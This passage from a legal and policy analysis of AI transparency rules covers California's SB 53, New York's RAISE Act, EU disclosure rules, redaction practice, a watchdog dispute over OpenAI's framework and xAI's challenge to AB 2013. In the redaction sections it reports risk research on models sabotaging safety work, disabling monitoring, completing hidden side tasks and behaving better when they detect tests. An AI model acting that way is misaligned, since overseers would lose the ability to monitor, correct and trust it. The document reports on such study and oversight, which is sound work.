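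The closest parallel is *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), in which a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withhold safety reports that a nuclear industry institute had given it voluntarily, on condition that it keep them confidential. Northlight's position is a little weaker, because state law forced it to report and CAISI may not have promised it confidentiality.

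In *CREW v. Department of Justice* (2023), the same court also made it harder to call a record commercial. The Justice Department had withheld the names of companies that helped it obtain a drug for executions. The court held that commercial harm from disclosure is not enough to make information commercial. The journalist could argue that the report describes a model's behaviour, not Northlight's business, and Northlight could reply that the model is its product.

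An executive order from 1987 normally requires a federal agency to warn a company before releasing information the company has marked as confidential. But California need not tell Northlight that it has passed the report on. Northlight would therefore be wise to mark the original report as confidential, so that federal officials know to consult the company and it has time to sue to prevent disclosure.

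### Reporting to Washington instead

California and New York can each designate a comparable federal law, regulation or guidance document under which developers may report incidents instead of following the state's own rules. In California, a developer that chooses the federal standard tells Cal OES, and failing to meet that standard then violates SB 53.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
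| Must the state receive each report? | No | Yes, a copy at the same time as the federal agency |
| Law governing a public request for the report | FOIA, if only the federal agency has it | FOIA for the federal copy, state law for the state's copy |

Under California's version, the state could end up with less information than it gets now. If Northlight reported only to a federal agency, Cal OES might have nothing about the incident to include in its annual report. The California Attorney General could still seek a penalty for a missing report, but would have to ask the federal agency whether Northlight had filed one, and the agency might not be able to answer if it had classified the report. New York avoids this problem by requiring its own copy, but that gives hackers another target.

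Neither state appears to have designated a federal standard as of early December 2026, and New York's law does not take effect until January. The White House framework would be a poor candidate because it is voluntary and focuses on cyber capabilities, while the state laws also cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. State officials would also have to compare their reporting requirements with the framework's, which the administration has not published.

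## What the public can read: frameworks, transparency reports and redactions

Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to post a safety framework on their websites and, with each new frontier model, a transparency report. Anyone can read these without filing a records request. New York's matching requirements start on January 1, 2027. The EU requires developers to publish less. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers to describe their training data. Developers write all of these documents, so they make the first decision about what to leave out.

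| Document | Who publishes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework (California, New York) | Large frontier developers | Continuously, with a review every year |
| Transparency report (California, New York) | All frontier developers, but only large ones must summarize risks | By the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Training-content summary (EU AI Act) | Providers of general-purpose models | When the model goes on the market |
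| Summarised framework and Model Report (EU Code of Practice) | Signatories with systemic-risk models | If and insofar as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks |
| Training-data documentation (AB 2013) | Developers of generative AI that Californians can use | Before release or a substantial update |

### Frameworks and transparency reports

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists ten topics that a large developer's published framework must cover. These include how the developer decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased weights. The framework must also address the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The state sets no danger thresholds, but a developer must comply with the framework it publishes, which makes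 previously voluntary commitments legally binding.

New York requires slightly more from a developer's framework than California does. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while the amended RAISE Act on the New York State Senate's website requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A developer will probably publish one framework for both states, in which case New York's wording could also give Californians a more detailed document.

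Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that the plan covers how the company evaluates the risks of cyberattacks, biological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control, and how it would respond to an incident. Anthropic had endorsed the law, partly because it leaves developers flexibility in how they carry out their safety measures. Because of that flexibility, two companies' frameworks may use different thresholds for the same danger, and comparing them takes some expertise.

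A developer can change its framework at any time, but if the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore weaken a promise, release a model under the weaker version and tell the public a few weeks later. The act doesn't settle which version binds the developer in the meantime.

The transparency report does not have to be detailed. A smaller frontier developer need only publish its website, a way to contact it, and basic facts about the model: the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also include summaries of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. The act requires only summaries of the assessments, although Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes the reports as including the assessments themselves.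 A developer can put all this in a system card, the document about a model's tests and limits that most large developers already publish at release.

Both acts require a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, so a model that never leaves the company needs none. Deployment means making the model available to a third party, but not mainly for development or evaluation. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an internal Anthropic model, known as Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic has no plans to release it and has not run the full set of pre-release tests on it. The public knows about Model 2 because Anthropic discussed it in an August 2026 risk report, a kind of document that neither state's law mentions.

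### What the EU makes public

Under the EU AI Act, most of a developer's safety documentation goes to officials and downstream companies. The main document providers must publish is a summary of the model's training content, which follows a template from the AI Office. According to AGORA's copy of the Code of Practice's Transparency chapter, some of what a signatory records in its confidential Model Documentation may also have to appear in this summary in shorter form. The summary contains no information about whether the model is dangerous.

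Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories publish summarised versions of their frameworks and Model Reports only if, and insofar as, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The signatory is the first to decide whether it is necessary. A company could reasonably argue that the AI Office already has the full Model Report and can assess the risk without public help. Anyone who wanted a summary published would have to explain what outsiders could add, such as noticing that the company's tests missed a known way around its safeguards.

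The condition makes little difference for the biggest American developers, because Europeans can read the frameworks and system cards that these companies publish to comply with California law. It matters more for a model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 computing operations. The EU presumes that such a model has systemic risk, but California's threshold is higher, so the developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report there. Unless the developer publishes something voluntarily, the Code's conditional summary may be the only public account of the model's risks.

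### Removing text and leaving it out

California and New York share a redaction rule that lets a developer remove text only on a short list of grounds, such as trade secrecy and public safety. The developer must describe and justify each removal and keep the unredacted text for five years. The acts don't specify when the five years begin, though the date of publication is the obvious choice.

Embarrassment is not a permitted reason for redaction, and neither is commercial sensitivity unless the information is a trade secret. Suppose Northlight's draft transparency report describes the method that defeats its pathogen safeguards and gives the failure rate as 12 in 100. Northlight can remove the method, note that it did so for public safety, and keep the original, but it would struggle to justify redacting the failure rate.

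Northlight could instead leave the number out without redacting it. The acts require a summary of the results, so the company could write that its safeguards "blocked most harmful requests." That statement would be accurate, and the company wouldn't have to justify it because nothing was redacted. The only limit is the ban on materially false or misleading statements. Unlike a redaction, the omission wouldn't alert readers that something is missing.

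Neither act expressly requires developers to give a regulator the unredacted text, so the public cannot obtain it through public-records laws either. The five-year rule mainly helps someone with the power to demand the preserved copy. In California, that is most likely the Attorney General, who can subpoena documents in an investigation, as Rob Bonta did with OpenAI in September, or seek them from the opposing party in a lawsuit. New York's Attorney General can also issue subpoenas when investigating repeated or persistent fraud or illegality by a business. DIGIT might issue a regulation requiring developers to file the text, and auditors in Illinois will read unredacted text starting in 2028.

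A subpoena works poorly as a routine check on redactions because the Attorney General needs some reason to suspect a particular one, and the main evidence available is the developer's own description of what it removed. An employee who has read the full text could supply a reason. Otherwise, the Attorney General may be unable to tell whether a redaction hides a training method or a broken promise.

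### Five redactions that an outsider read

Anthropic has let an outside reviewer read the text it removed from its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. The report argues that there is a "very low but not negligible" risk that the model will contribute to a catastrophe by acting on its own, for example by corrupting safety research or disabling its monitoring. The company removed some passages because they would directly help people misuse models. It removed others to protect business secrets, where it judged that the public would benefit too little to justify publishing them.

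The reviewer was METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It assessed two versions of the report, and METR (2026) recommends its review of the first, from February 11, because it covers the report as originally received. Anthropic also gave METR a draft of an internal critique and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March 3 version, gives a verdict on the redactions. METR considered what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were right, whether it had balanced them fairly against the public's interest, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

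Anthropic made five redactions and labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR agreed that three of those passages contained intellectual property. It judged that the fourth did not, but accepted that it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic labelled the fifth redaction as protecting public safety, and METR would have added operational security to the label.

METR concluded that in all five cases disclosure would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It thought the company could have released some information from one passage with little downside. The redacted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions, and METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating. METR (2025) had also found the redactions in an earlier pilot report justified on balance.

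This is good evidence that Anthropic did not black out anything alarming in that report. It is weaker evidence about redactions in general, because a company with something to hide is less likely to invite METR to read it. The state rule may not have applied, because it covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with the act, and Anthropic presented the report as meeting its own policy. If the rule had applied, the passage without intellectual property would have had to qualify as a trade secret, because commercial sensitivity alone is not a permitted ground for redaction. However, under its own test Anthropic also weighs the public benefit of disclosure, which the statutes don't require once a developer shows that a redaction is necessary.

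Information that Anthropic left out of the report seems to have mattered more than the five redactions. Several things METR learned in private correspondence changed its assessment.

- Anthropic had used an older Claude model to score its training tasks for whether they might reward a model for seeking power. In the report, it excluded "a small minority" of tasks on which the scoring had failed. It told METR that the figure was 4 percent and that people had checked those tasks, and METR downgraded its concern from significant to minor.
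- Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 for the older model's good record to be reassuring. After learning how much the scale and training had changed, and running its own tests, METR thought the differences might be too large for strong reassurance.
- In one test, Opus 4.6 had to complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiments had flaws and that the model probably performs worse than reported. METR worried a little less about that ability and a little more about undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

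The public report omitted these facts without marking any redaction, so readers had no sign that they were missing. METR said explicitly that it did not review whether Anthropic should have included each fact, but it published them, which is how the public learned the 4 percent figure.

METR's strongest objections concerned evidence that the public could also read, so an expert without special access could have raised them. METR thought the model might recognise artificial tests and behave better in them, and that a small survey of Anthropic employees was poor evidence of the model's limits.

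### An incident removed in full

Anthropic's later reports contain larger redactions. In the contents list of a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic replaced an appendix's title with "[Appendix redacted]", so the list doesn't show even the appendix's subject.

Anthropic removed the whole account of one incident from its August 2026 risk report, according to The Next Web. Before publishing, the company had given Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code and asked it whether the draft omitted, misrepresented or over-redacted anything. The model called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful. But it rated the removed incident among the most informative about the alignment of Anthropic's models, meaning whether they behave as the company intends. It argued that "the public record is poorer for its absence" and that Anthropic could have published an abstracted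 version.

Anthropic published this criticism with the report and called it fair, which suggests it was not trying to hide the incident. Still, a Claude model is a poor substitute for an outside reviewer of Claude models' behavior, and the model's own comments mention this conflict of interest. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, can demand an external audit of these reports but had not done so.

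The same report corrected an omission that no check of redactions could have caught. For eleven months, until April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its answers. About 50,000 people had access, and the system did not log the traffic for review. Staff later examined the riskiest conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic had not considered these platforms when it wrote its February report, and has now raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low.

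METR could have approved every redaction in the February report and still missed the problem, because Anthropic had not yet noticed it. SB 53 doesn't expressly require a developer to correct an old assessment. The correction may have reached the public only because Anthropic makes a practice of publishing risk reports, although a developer that promised such reports in its framework would have to publish them.

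### Checking OpenAI against its own framework

Publication lets outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made this comparison for OpenAI and alleged that the company had violated SB 53.

OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In the system card, OpenAI said this was the first launch it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its published account of how it handles dangerous abilities. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level and applied the label as a precaution. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework requires extra safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.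 The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for models that combine high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. Based on tests and the judgment of internal experts, it had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the system card.

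Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. He thought OpenAI should have admitted that it hadn't followed its plan, or changed the plan before the release. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a materially modified framework with a justification, so if OpenAI changed what its framework meant, it should have done so in a revised framework rather than a system card. This requirement would not apply if OpenAI only explained what the framework had always meant.

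OpenAI's treatment of uncertainty is harder to defend. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. It responded to uncertainty about cybersecurity by assuming the model might be dangerous, but to uncertainty about autonomy by concluding that the model had not shown the ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a good reason to want to see the tests and the experts' reasoning, though it doesn't prove the new model met OpenAI's definition.

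Whether OpenAI violated SB 53 may depend on which duty the state enforces. The law excuses a false or misleading statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, and an honest reading of unclear wording might qualify. The duty to comply with a published framework has no such exception, so a court could find that OpenAI broke its framework even if it sincerely believed it had complied.

No official finding on the allegation appears to be public. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office's November lawsuit against OpenAI also accuses the company of deceptive safety promises, but that case followed the Hugging Face break-in.

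Outsiders used the framework again after that break-in. Calvin told Fortune (2026) in July that the internal model involved seemed to meet the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI must put safeguards in place before continuing development. The Midas Project's founder read the framework the same way. OpenAI had not released the model, so this time there was no system card, and outsiders had only the framework and public accounts of the incident to work from.

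Both disputes show the value of specific promises. They also give companies a reason to make vaguer ones, since nobody could have accused OpenAI of skipping a safeguard it had never named. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* objects that companies write the standards they are judged by, and that these standards are largely inadequate. New York's requirement for detail should make it a little harder for developers to escape scrutiny by being vague.

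### Can a state force a company to publish what it calls a secret?

SB 53 avoids much of the conflict over trade secrets by allowing redactions. AB 2013 has no similar provision, and xAI, the developer of Grok, is challenging the law in federal court. *xAI v. Bonta* is the most direct test so far of how much a state can make an AI developer publish.

Under AB 2013, a developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training data that addresses twelve topics. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, explains that these include:

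- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- how many data points they contain, which a developer may give as a range;
- whether they include copyrighted material or personal information;
- whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- when it collected the data;
- whether it used synthetic data.

The law took effect on January 1, 2026 and applies to systems released since January 2022. It covers developers of any size, with exceptions for certain security, aviation and defense systems. It contains no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

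xAI makes two main arguments. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without just compensation, and xAI says that forcing it to publish trade secrets would do that. It also says that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. In its reply brief, it argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. California answers that the law asks for general facts about a product, which help people judge its biases and limits, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

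On March 4, 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), he accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets but found xAI's claims about its own too abstract. On the speech claim, he treated the summaries as probably commercial speech. He therefore applied a middle level of scrutiny, less demanding than the strict test xAI wanted, and found that the company had not shown it was likely to win.

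The takings ruling resembles the European decision against PTC Therapeutics, though the legal claims differ. In both cases, a company asserted a broad right to secrecy and lost because it did not explain what the secret was. If an AI developer gave a detailed explanation in a public court filing, it could reveal the secret, but courts can receive such evidence under seal.

Other companies' disclosures also weaken xAI's position. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad categories, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. If the state accepts a summary that general, xAI could probably comply without revealing anything valuable. However, an illustrator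 who wants to know whether a company trained on a particular drawing would learn very little from such a summary.

xAI's best point on the takings claim may be the law's reach into the past. Sokhansanj explains that the claim depends on whether a company could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information. A developer that assembled a dataset in 2022 did not know that California would later ask about it. A company building a model today knows the disclosure rules in advance and would find it harder to claim surprise.

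xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard argument on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI, and AB 2013 stays in force meanwhile. Even a ruling for xAI would decide only whether to suspend enforcement against the company for now, because the constitutional claims themselves are still unresolved.

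If xAI won on trade secrets, the ruling would probably do limited damage to SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Sokhansanj describes SB 53's redactions as a "safety valve", since a developer that can remove its trade secrets has little ground to complain that the state took them. A win on speech would be more serious, because the state would still be ordering the company to publish whatever it didn't redact. SB 53 may be more exposed to a speech challenge than AB 2013, because courts more readily let a state compel factual statements. The size of a dataset is a fact, whereas a summary of catastrophic risk includes the developer's judgment.

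Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling broad enough to nullify other disclosure laws, including future ones. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) page summarizes a brief supporting California. The brief argues that companies control nearly all the information about how their systems work and that transparency laws can break that monopoly. If the appeals court sides with xAI, a state that still wants the information could ask developers to file it confidentially. Confidential filing would address most of the trade-secret objection and perhaps some of the speech objection, but the public could no longer read the information.
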